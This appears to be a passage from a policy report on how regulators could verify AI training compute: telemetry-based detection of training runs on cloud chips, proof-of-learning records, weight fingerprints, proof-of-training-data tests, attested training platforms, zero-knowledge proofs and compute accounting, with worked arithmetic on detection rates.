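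Scientific computing is harder to distinguish from AI by scale alone, because a climate simulation can also occupy many chips for weeks and exchange a lot of data between them. But simulations often need more precise numbers than AI does and make less use of the circuits that multiply low-precision matrices, so a provider can see the difference by measuring activity in those circuits.

Total energy use alone cannot reliably distinguish training from inference. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, but the provider does not know how many tokens a customer has processed. A busy chatbot could use as much electricity in a day as a training run, so a classifier also needs data on how power and memory use change over time.

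### Tests with ordinary and disguised workloads

Early research showed that such patterns were recognisable when nobody was hiding them. Classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which covers more than 3,000 workloads, reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model. Heim and colleagues warned that much research in this field relied on workloads the researchers had run themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator.

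*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the largest of the newer experiments, with 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters built into the chip once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, and a classifier then labelled each workload as training or not training.

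The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other workloads. When it was trained on any eight of the nine chip models, it was more than 99% accurate on the ninth. Reading the counters does not noticeably slow the customer's work, whereas an earlier method based on a detailed profiling tool made workloads at least 13 times slower.

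Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier for detecting training runs, nearly half of which were disguised. Over five rounds, they devised ways to make training look like something else and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one type at a time out of its training data and measured its accuracy on that type. Accuracy averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with inside knowledge of the classifier, but it was 43% against the hardest disguise. The classifier did best when training used several chips at once, catching at least 99.6% of those runs, but no test used more than eight chips.

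The result also depends on genuine counter readings. A cloud customer would struggle to forge them because it controls its own software but not the provider's machines. An operator that owns the machines could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need tamper-resistant hardware and signed readings in that case.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 instead of using the counters. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, taking ten million measurements a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

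They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. For three of the four disguises, a detector trained only on the other three caught at least 99% of the recordings. For the remaining disguise, it caught between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule based on the power dip during an update raised this to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may do worse against others. Every training recording also contained at least one complete update, whereas a five-second recording of a training run with longer steps could miss the update.

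Disguising the training cut its speed by 28% to 69%, so the same amount of training would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. The extra chip-hours would appear on the bill, where the customer can't hide them, and might push the run over a size limit that it would have stayed under without the disguise.

Both experiments support the claim that providers can recognise training, though neither shows that the method works on tens of thousands of chips. The results also would not settle who qualifies for the recommender exemption in the November 2026 rule, because recommender systems need training too and neither experiment tested whether its classifier could tell one kind of AI model from another.

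### Twenty training runs in a million workloads

A detector that looks excellent in a laboratory can be almost useless in a data centre, because reportable training runs are so rare. Suppose a provider handles one million workloads a year, of which 20 are training runs that it must report. Its detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

true alerts = 20 × 0.99 ≈ 20

false alarms = 999,980 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

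Only about one alert in 500 is correct. At one working day per alert, the false alarms would take about 45 investigators a year to check. By contrast, about 97% of the positive results in Rahman and Tajdari's test were correct, because more than 60% of their runs were training.

The provider can reduce the false alarms in three steps. First, it uses billing data to exclude every customer with too few chip-hours to reach the threshold. This also removes small training runs, which a training detector would correctly identify even though nobody has to report them. In this example, 2,000 workloads remain, including all 20 reportable runs.

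The provider then asks these customers what they are doing. If the developers of 18 reportable runs declare them, the provider can report those runs directly and use the detector on the remaining 1,982 workloads. A second check on each alert then confirms 95% of real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms.

| Stage | Workloads checked | Correct alerts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1,000,000 | 20 | 10,000 |
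| With a size cut-off | 2,000 | 20 | 20 |
| With declared runs set aside | 1,982 | 2 | 20 |
| With a second check | 22 | 2 | 1 |

Declarations lower the share of alerts that are correct from half to about one in 11, but the 18 correct alerts they remove concerned developers who had already come forward. The two correct alerts that remain concern the developers a regulator most needs to find.

The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the detector. Another classifier run on the same power readings might repeat the detector's error. Network records, a contract or an interview with the customer would be better evidence, and an auditor could also repeat part of a declared run.

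Once these filters are in place, missed cases become a bigger problem than false alarms. A developer that hides a run from its provider may also disguise it. If the detector catches only 43% of such runs, as in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest test, it will on average find fewer than one of the two. Both would still be on the list of 2,000 that meet the size cut-off, and a regulator could inspect a random sample of that list regardless of the detector's results.

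Longer workloads also produce more false alerts. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figure is for 30-second stretches of telemetry, and a 30-day job contains 86,400 of them. If a detector raised a false alert on 3.06% of them, one innocent customer's job would trigger more than 2,600 alerts. A provider should judge the pattern over hours or days and issue at most one alert per job.

### From an alert to a penalty

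An alert helps enforcement only if the provider has to report it. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers normally keep their records to themselves and report when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, although regulators might require routine reports of large training runs. Cloud companies already have a similar duty to report child sexual abuse material. A numerical trigger would be easier to enforce than "reasonable grounds". For example, the law could require a report whenever a customer passes a set number of chip-hours and the detector's output conflicts with what the customer declared. The law would also need to penalize providers that fail to report, because otherwise it would be safer for them to stay silent.

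The provider must also keep the evidence long enough for investigators to use it. They may not hear of a training run until its model has been on the market for a year or more, so the five-year retention period for export records would be a sensible minimum here too. Storage is a minor cost, since nine readings a second from 32,500 chips over 90 days come to about 2.3 trillion numbers, or roughly nine terabytes at four bytes each.

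Reports from different providers have to be comparable. If a developer spreads a run of 10^26 FLOP evenly over four cloud companies, each sees about 18 million chip-hours and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold. Nobody can add these up unless all four identify the customer's ultimate parent, count chips and hours in the same way and state what utilisation they assumed. Heim and colleagues would have providers report the speed of computation as well as the total. If a developer began a run with one provider and finished it with another, both would then see an unusually large number of chips in use.

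Splitting a training run has become more practical. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that newer training methods need much less communication between sites. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Detecting a split run would be difficult unless providers share information, though according to the paper, it is unclear how likely anyone is to try splitting one.

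An earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), proposed that providers share information to identify customers who buy from several of them. It would be better for a public authority to combine the reports, because cloud companies compete and sharing directly would reveal their largest customers to rivals. The authority could also look up who owns a shell company, which an individual provider may be unable to do.

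Customers need a chance to respond before they lose access. Before the second check, about 20 of the 22 alerts in the example concern innocent customers, and cutting off a hospital's research project because of a power reading could do serious harm. Heim and colleagues call for an appeal process and a way to correct violations. But a warning gives a guilty customer time to delete files or move elsewhere, so the provider should preserve its own records before asking questions.

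### Monitoring for billing and abuse

Cloud companies already look for unusual use to protect their own business. Someone who mines cryptocurrency on a hijacked account leaves the provider with an unpaid bill, and a failing machine can interrupt a customer's work. To prevent such losses, providers monitor power, traffic and utilisation, and some exchange customer information with other companies to detect fraud. Providers can suspend an account under their terms of service without proving anything to a regulator.

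The same tools could find an undeclared training run, but the provider has less reason to look because the developer is a paying customer. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would bring in about $140 million, and a provider that reported it might lose the customer to a competitor that scrutinized its customers less. A law requiring all providers in a country to report such runs would remove much of that disadvantage within the country, though developers could still move abroad.

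Voluntary monitoring is easier to update when new chips and algorithms change the signs of training. Legislators could keep that advantage by requiring providers to detect and report large runs but letting them choose the detector. To check that the detector works, the regulator could pose as an ordinary customer, run its own training jobs and see whether the provider notices them.

### What the measurements reveal about customers

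Power and memory readings contain no code or training data, so Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving. But the readings can still be commercially sensitive. A competitor that knew how many chips a developer was using, and for how long, could estimate the size of the developer's next model and guess when it would be released.

More detailed measurements can expose confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and parameters of AI models, and that some have reconstructed users' text from the way a model routes its work internally. A sensor that takes ten million readings a second could therefore be used for industrial espionage. It would be safer for the provider or an auditor to analyse the readings on site and send the regulator only the customer's name, the result and the amount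 of computation. The raw data could stay in storage unless an investigator obtained a legal order for it.

Privacy law offers developers limited protection here, because the EU's data protection regulation covers people and generally not companies. Foreign customers may worry more about governments gaining access to their information. Heim and colleagues point out that Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and that the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts in 2022 under foreign-surveillance powers. A European customer might reasonably worry about who else could read a report sent to Washington. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the customer's own government, which would then share some of the information with the United States.

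Some chips can also run programs in a sealed area that the cloud company can't read. A customer could in principle use this to prove a fact, such as which safety test it ran, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested the method in ordinary commercial use.

### Developers that own their data centres

The proposal works best when the provider and the developer are separate companies. But Google trains models in its own data centres, and other leading developers have had close financial ties with their providers, such as OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that both sides in such a partnership benefit from fast progress, which gives them an unusually strong incentive to agree on a false report. They would apply the same duties to a provider's own use of compute, so that a company could not avoid them by claiming to have no customer.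 They also suggest whistleblower protection, outside scrutiny and possibly licences for providers.

Telemetry loses much of its value if a company monitors itself, because the company could replay last month's readings from running a chatbot while its chips train a new model. An outside auditor could attach power sensors like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used, but they acknowledge that this requires physical access and probably a continuous presence on site.

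The auditor would need sensors on only a random sample of chips. If a hidden run used 10% of a data centre's chips, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. This assumes the owner can't move the work away from chips with sensors, so the auditor would have to conceal or regularly change the sample.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores how to infer a chip's activity from timing and memory behaviour, without relying on the manufacturer's counters, when neither the chip nor the computer around it is trustworthy. Saleh K. presents the results as statistical indications that could complement other controls, so on their own they would be a weak basis for a penalty.

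### When computing moves from training to use

Monitoring for large training runs becomes less useful as developers put more computing power into inference. A model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training but might take only 10^24 if the model did more work on each question. The EU's training threshold and Executive Order 14110 would both have missed such a model, because neither counts computation after training.

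The boundary between training and inference is also becoming less distinct. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and then learns from the better ones, so a single job alternates between inference and training. In an earlier paper on hardware controls, Ansari warned that the two could become harder to separate as their computing patterns converge. A detector designed to classify each job as one or the other might label most of a reinforcement learning job as inference.

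A provider can still measure inference by volume, since it knows how many chips a customer uses to serve a model. But volume is a poor indicator of risk, because a popular homework helper may use far more computing power than a group planning a cyberattack. To tell them apart, someone would have to read what users ask and what the model answers, which is much more intrusive than recording a chip's temperature. Inference also differs from training in scale. A large training run has one customer and lasts for months, while a chatbot handles huge numbers of short requests, many sent automatically by other software.

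*Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of governing inference and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. That rating doesn't measure whether they would withstand deliberate evasion. None of the 20 was adequate against a company or agency with state-level resources that ran the model itself.

The November 2026 rule avoids most of this difficulty because its capacity limit covers both training and inference. That limit is much easier to enforce from billing records, but the rule treats a chatbot and a new military model almost the same.

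## Training records that can be checked by re-running

A cloud company's power readings can show that a customer trained a model, and its billing records can put an upper bound on how much computing the customer used. Neither can show which model the training produced or what data it used. A regulator may need to know both, for example to learn whether a model above a training-compute threshold was trained on code for breaking into computers. Only the developer has this information, so the regulator needs a way to test the developer's account.

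Repeating the whole training run would be the most direct test, but it would take as much compute as the original. Researchers have therefore looked for records that let an inspector repeat a small part of the run and draw conclusions about the rest.

### Repeating part of a training run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training record that can be checked by re-running, to settle disputes over who owns a model. Only the real developer should have this record, even if a thief has copied the finished weights.

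Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each based on one batch of data:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and the learning rate sets how far to move the weights in the opposite direction. Anyone who has the old weights, the batch and the settings can repeat the step.

The developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. It also records which data went into each batch, a hash of that data, and settings such as the learning rate. It then encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date. The data can stay private until the verifier asks for it, because the verifier can use the hashes to detect any substitution.

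To check a segment, the verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues propose checking the segments where the weights changed most, since a forged history is likely to contain large jumps. In their tests, one pass through the data took 390 steps. If a developer saved a checkpoint every 39 steps and the verifier repeated one segment per pass, the check would take a tenth as much computation as the training.

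The starting weights also need to be checked. New weights should be random, and a statistical test could usually detect training after only a handful of steps. A developer that starts from an existing model must supply that model's own training record.

A verified record would remove the uncertainty over utilisation in the Llama 3 example. It contains the number of parameters and training tokens, so an inspector could calculate the FLOP from those instead of estimating it from chip-hours.

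### Small numerical differences

Re-running a training segment rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of operations. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. In a different order, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary with timing, hardware and software. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences grow.

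Jia and colleagues measured this growth on ResNet-20, a small image classifier that they trained for 78,000 steps. They expressed the error from repeating the training as a share of the typical distance between two independently trained models. The error was about 96% when they repeated the entire run with the same starting weights and data order, and about 0.1% when they repeated a single step. Saving one checkpoint per pass through the data, which many developers do anyway, kept the error well below that of a full repeat.

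The verifier has to set a tolerance above the error of honest repeats but below the distance between unrelated models. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a measure that takes account of how much training happened in the segment:

relative error = gap between the two end points ÷ average distance travelled from the starting checkpoint

Suppose the weights move 10 units in a segment and the verifier's re-run ends 0.2 units from the reported checkpoint, a relative error of 2%. If several honest re-runs differ by up to 3%, a tolerance of 4% would accept this segment and reject one with an error of 15%. A looser tolerance would leave more room for undeclared training, and a stricter one would fail honest developers whose hardware varied more. The right tolerance depends on the model, the hardware and the distance between checkpoints, so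 a regulator could not set a single legal limit for all developers.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a mismatch in an ordinary hash check after retraining proves nothing. It recommends using hashes for the stages that repeat exactly, such as preparing the data, and other methods for the training itself.

Developers can also make training repeat exactly. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model, with about a billion parameters judging by its name, whose training operations all give the same result on different machines. Its developers published the training data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer. If the result differed from the record by even one bit, that would show the record was false. But the core matrix calculations ran several times slower than in standard software, and the library that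 makes them repeatable is proprietary.

For the 4.4-million-chip-hour run from the first section, a threefold slowdown would add 8.8 million chip-hours, or about $18 million at $2 each. Repeating 1% of the original run would cost about $88,000. Approximate checks with a tolerance are therefore far cheaper for a large developer than exact repetition, although their results are easier to dispute.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) suggests that making a computation exactly repeatable may not always slow it down so much. On Nvidia hardware, a finished model's outputs can be repeated bit for bit without slower settings if the software avoids certain operations and the operator records details such as the chip model and exact weights. Nobody has shown the same for large training runs, in which thousands of chips must also combine their results in a fixed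 order.

### Fingerprints of model weights

Proof-of-learning assumes that a developer wants to show its training history, but a regulator may face a developer that would rather hide it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes making the chips record evidence that the developer then has to explain.

At random moments, firmware on each chip would briefly pause the chip's work and copy the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. The chip would keep only a hash of the copy as a fingerprint. The timing must be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. A large model is spread across many chips, so each fingerprint covers only part of it.

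Inspectors would later choose chips at random from a register of owners. They would compare each chip's serial number with the register, read the fingerprints of model weights stored on the chip and look for signs of tampering. For every fingerprint, the developer would have to produce a training transcript with the data, settings and checkpoints that led to those weights. The inspectors would re-run parts of the transcript and check whether the result matched.

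The developer would at first hand over only hashes of the transcript, to protect trade secrets. It would supply the full transcript inside a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. If the developer refused to explain a fingerprint, Shavit would treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

Owners would need transcripts for everything the sampled chips had trained, even small projects. Without a transcript, an inspector cannot tell whether a fingerprint came from a short experiment or a run above the legal limit.

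The scheme also needs hardware and software that do not exist yet. The firmware must find the weights in memory, but each developer's program may store them in a different place. Until the firmware can distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling, some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need only one chip from a suspicious run to start asking questions. If a share *f* of the chips took part and inspectors sample *s* chips at random, the chance of including at least one is

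1 − (1 − f)^s

The term (1 − f) is the chance that a single sampled chip was not involved, and raising it to the power *s* gives the chance that none were. If 1% of chips took part in an undeclared run, a sample of 300 gives

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

| Share of chips in the run | 30 sampled | 300 sampled | 3,000 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
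| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends on the share used in a training run and hardly at all on the owner's total. Inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to find a run that used 1% of them, whether the owner had 100,000 or a million.

A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer to avoid detection. Suppose an owner has a million chips and inspectors sample 300 each month. If the 4.4-million-chip-hour run lasts one month, it occupies about 6,100 chips, and the inspectors have an 84% chance of sampling at least one. Over six months, the run needs only about 1,000 chips, but six rounds of inspection give the inspectors about an 83% chance. Shavit finds that, in general, an evader gains less than 5% from a longer run.

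The sample must be somewhat larger because some chips will not have recorded a fingerprint. In Shavit's worked figures, each chip records one every ten days on average, so about 17% of the chips would record none during an 18-day run. This raises the sample in the 1% example from 300 to about 360. Fingerprints from before the run passed the legal limit would not prove a breach either, so his guarantee covers only runs at least twice the limit.

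Shavit estimated that catching any run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year worldwide. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require around 232 inspectors, compared with 280 at the IAEA in 2021. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI estimates that there are already 20.2 million frontier chips, about twice as many, though its count includes slower chips. Even so, governments have staffed inspectorates of this size before. The weakest part of the scheme is the transcript check, which Shavit left as an open problem.

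### Forged histories

Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from finished weights to a false history would take at least as much computation as honest training. Other researchers then found forgeries that took less computation and passed the original checks. A forger can choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the finished weights, design data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, or join the histories of two different runs.

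Regulators face a harder problem than the owners of stolen models. A thief gains little from forging a training record if the forgery costs more than training a new model, but a developer hiding a banned run might be willing to pay twice the cost of training. Proof-of-learning offers no protection against such a developer.

Choi and colleagues respond with proof-of-training-data, a set of tests for whether the declared data really produced the model. Their main defence against forged starting points and designed data is to stop the developer from choosing the starting weights or the order of the data. A public formula turns the hashes of all the training data into a seed, a number that determines both. Changing one document changes both unpredictably. The developer can't design data to have a particular effect at step 5,000, because it doesn't know what the weights will be then or which data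 will come up.

The second defence uses a habit of language models, which predict text unusually well just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the text being tested

If the declared training history is true, memorisation of each batch of text should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it, then slowly fade. A verifier can look for this pattern by running the checkpoints on a small sample of the data, without retraining.

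The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and tested false histories on it. They also found the memorisation pattern in published checkpoints of Pythia language models with up to a billion parameters. By the formula in the first section, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and the European threshold is 1.5 million times higher.

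| False claim | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|
| Two runs joined and presented as one | The weights jumped at the join, and memorisation of earlier data stopped abruptly |
| Invented checkpoints that smooth over such a jump | The checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data that supposedly produced them |
| Training on less data than declared | The memorisation test flagged a shortfall of as little as 5% in a segment |
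| Training on extra, undeclared data | The memorisation test missed it, but the weights moved unusually far and a repeat of the segment confirmed the difference |

The method is weakest in the last case, which matters most to a regulator looking for forbidden data. The verifier can't test for memorisation of text it has never seen. In their experiments, Choi and colleagues could detect an extra 5% of computer code in one segment, but they warn that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. Re-running segments at random would help little. If a developer added data to one segment in 1,000, re-running 50 would find it only about 5% of the time. The tests also can't detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a developer can insert with very small changes to the weights.

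The new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training when they use 1% of the data. For the 4.4-million-chip-hour run, that would be roughly 57,000 chip-hours. Repeating segments takes additional compute, and the verifier needs hardware similar to the developer's. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the verifier's work by having the developer repeat a chosen segment and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier then picks a shorter segment from those checkpoints, and the process continues until the segment is short enough for the verifier to repeat.

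Some of this evidence may hold up well at larger scale, since the memorisation pattern became clearer as models grew. But the pattern weakened near the end of training, when the weights change less. A developer could also disguise large changes by declaring false settings, and nobody has established whether doing so would harm the model.

Reinforcement learning poses a more basic limitation because the model generates much of its own training data, so nobody can calculate a seed from the full dataset before training starts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) raises the same limitation and adds that the developer must show confidential data, weights and code to the verifier. A copyright owner would usually want to know that a developer did *not* use a particular dataset, but the paper treats proving this as an unsolved problem.

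Developers may resist the disclosure even when the request is modest. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust to license training data, and would use proof-of-learning to check that a developer had trained only on that data. The paper predicts that commercial concerns would make developers reluctant to reveal their transcripts. A trusted cluster would reduce the commercial risk, but somebody would have to build it and keep its hardware up to date.

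### A platform that runs the training

Alternatively, a third party can run the training and keep the records. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that produces a signed AI bill of materials, a structured list of the data, software and settings used to build a model.

A developer sends the platform a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The platform runs a fixed training program in an isolated environment that the developer can't enter. When training ends, the platform hashes the inputs and outputs, including the finished model, and signs the list of hashes with its own key. Anyone can check the signature and confirm that a file matches its hash on the list. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the recorded files.

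Producing the bill took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. That was 3% of a 13-second job and less than 0.2% of one lasting nearly four minutes. The tests ran on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Larger files take longer to hash, but the added time would still be small relative to training. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each fills 60 terabytes. A processor hashing one gigabyte a second would take about 17 hours to hash it, and several could share the work.

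The fixed program is a much bigger obstacle. The platform supports only classification (sorting items into categories) and regression (predicting numbers), and it accepts no custom code. Leading developers write their own training software and change it often. If the platform let them run it, they could interfere with the records, so Vandendriessche and colleagues limit developers' freedom to keep the bill reliable.

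Everyone who relies on the bill must also trust the platform. The platform signs every bill with the same key, so anyone who stole that key could forge any bill. An attacker who escaped from the isolated environment could tamper with the training. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service, but say the prototype is not intended for production use.

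Hardware attestation could shift some of this trust from the platform's operator to the chip maker. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe three systems that use it. Atlas records training and use inside a protected part of an Intel processor, Laminator produces signed statements about a model's training and properties, and AICert ties the data and settings to the finished weights. AICert supports only further training of existing models within one predefined program. Their comparison gives no model sizes for these systems. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* says that hardware-based attestation does not yet exist at the scale of frontier training.

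### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a declared program and dataset produced a model while keeping the data and weights secret. The verifier would not need to repeat any training or trust a platform.

The obstacle is computing time, because the developer has to prove every calculation in every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects results from earlier systems, in which the largest model was VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step on VGG-11. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run above would take 184 days. This estimate assumes that a GPT-2 step is no harder to prove than a VGG-11 step, although GPT-2 is about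 twelve times larger.

Other systems handle simpler methods. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents training proofs for XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and is popular for tables of data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early work covered such simple models. It adds that these proofs can hide the data but generally reveal the training method, which is often a trade secret for commercial developers.

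Despite its name, *zkLLMPoT* proves only how well a finished model performs, and nothing about how it was trained, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training. The developer first publishes a cryptographic value that commits it to the model's weights. The auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model performs on them. Because the questions arrive after the commitment, the developer can't train the model to pass that particular test.

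Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, with a test sequence of 512 tokens. They estimated these times for a complete proof by adding up the times for separate operations on artificial inputs. A regulator could one day use the method to check a claimed safety score without seeing the model, but not to check whether the model crossed a training-compute threshold, because two models with the same score may have taken very different amounts of computation to train.

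### What a regulator could use now

| Scheme | Largest model tested | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | ResNet-50, an image classifier | The records are usable now, but the original checks can be fooled |
| Weight fingerprints (Shavit) | None | A design that needs new firmware |
| Proof-of-training-data (Choi and colleagues) | 124 million parameters for false claims, 1 billion for memorisation | Suitable for trials and for choosing segments to investigate |
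| Exact repetition (*OPEN-1B*) | About 1 billion parameters | Works for a developer that accepts slower training |
| Training platform (Vandendriessche and colleagues) | Small classification and regression models | Prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Kaizen) | 10.1 million parameters | Far too slow for large models |
| Zero-knowledge proof of test results (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters, from timings of separate operations | Prototype |

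None of these schemes can yet be used on its own to determine whether a frontier developer has broken the law, but a regulator could require the record-keeping behind proof-of-learning now, without waiting for better tests. Developers already save checkpoints in case a machine fails. They would also have to keep the data order, settings, software versions and random seeds, and file a hash of the data and settings with the regulator before training began. Filing the hash early stops a developer from inventing a different history once it knows what the inspectors are looking for.

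Storage would be a noticeable but manageable expense. A checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and perhaps a terabyte with the extra values needed to resume training. A hundred of these larger checkpoints would fill about 100 terabytes.

With these records, an auditor could choose a few segments at random and watch the developer re-run them on its own machines. This would be weaker evidence than a test on independent hardware, but the auditor could take away small pieces to check elsewhere. At first, a failed re-run should lead to questions and further tests, because nobody has published tolerances for frontier training runs. A regulator could begin to set them by having several developers re-run honest segments on different clusters and report how much the results vary.

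Inspectors may also benefit from keeping some of their tests secret. A developer has to commit to its transcript before it knows how anyone will examine it, and Shavit compares this to the IAEA's practice of not disclosing all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. But secrecy would make it harder for an honest developer to contest a finding, so a penalty should rest on a test that the developer can see and repeat.

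### What a voluntary bill of materials leaves unproved

Most AI bills of materials today are far less demanding than the one from the training platform. Developers or their tools fill in a standard form after training. One such tool, ALOHA, compiles the bill from information developers have uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Vandendriessche and colleagues point out that ALOHA never observes the training, so it can't detect a substituted model or an unreported step. A developer's signature on the bill shows who made the claims and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the claims are true.

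Even a bill of materials from a trusted platform covers only what the developer submits. Suppose a developer trains a model on pirated books in its own data centre, then sends the model to the platform for a short final round of training on licensed text. The bill would accurately list the licensed text, the settings and the hash of the starting model, but not the pirated books. Proof-of-learning deals with this by requiring a separate record for any starting model, and a legal duty to provide a bill would need the same condition.

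The developer also chooses which model to submit, so it could train two versions, obtain a bill for the cleaner one and sell the other. A customer or regulator could detect the switch by hashing the model in use and comparing the result with the bill, but most users reach commercial models over the internet and never receive the file. Someone with access to the developer's servers would have to make the comparison.

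A correct hash also doesn't show whether the data was lawful or safe. Researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of images used for training. A bill of materials that listed LAION-5B with the right hash would have been accurate, but a reader would have had to examine the collection to learn of the abuse images.

Voluntary bills are still useful despite these gaps. A company that buys a model can use one to check whether the model was trained on a dataset later withdrawn for legal reasons, and an honest developer has little reason to mislead its customer. For enforcement, the law would have to require a bill for every model above the threshold, covering all its earlier training, and give an inspector access to the version in use. Even then, the inspector would need another way to find models that the developer never declared. Shavit similarly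 notes that a company couldn't prove it hadn't trained other models in secret by voluntarily publishing its training transcripts.

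## Compute accounting: showing that no undeclared training run took place

A training transcript can show that a developer carried out a particular run, but it cannot rule out undeclared ones. A regulator enforcing a training-compute threshold has to consider both declared and undeclared runs, because a developer can hide a run by leaving it out of its declarations.

The claim that no undeclared training run took place is harder to prove because it covers every chip the developer could have used and every hour those chips could have worked. An inspector can confirm that a cloud company runs the model its customers pay for by re-running a few of the model's answers. Confirming that the company isn't secretly training a larger model requires knowing what all of its chips were doing.

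Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose detecting undeclared training runs through compute accounting, which matches declared workloads against all the chip-hours available. RAND published the report as a working paper before peer review. It concerns agreements between states, where a government might help hide a training run, but much of it also applies to a national regulator checking a company.

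The verifier must show that the declared workloads ran and followed the rules, that the declared data centres ran nothing else, and that no undeclared data centres exist. An evader will target whichever check is easiest to defeat, so strong checks on declared workloads are of little use if nobody looks for undeclared chips.

### One month's accounts

The verifier counts the chips at a site and multiplies by the hours in the period to get the site's capacity in chip-hours. The owner then declares every workload. The verifier checks a sample of the declarations, for example by re-running parts of them, and subtracts the chip-hours it can confirm. Any that remain are suspect until the owner explains them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the owner's task as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

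In a hypothetical example, a site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days.

| Item | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 7,200,000 | Chip count by inspectors |
| Declared training run | 4,400,000 | Re-run of random segments |
| Declared inference | 1,900,000 | Re-run of random questions and answers |
| Repairs and idle time | 600,000 | Power readings |
| Unexplained | 300,000 | None |

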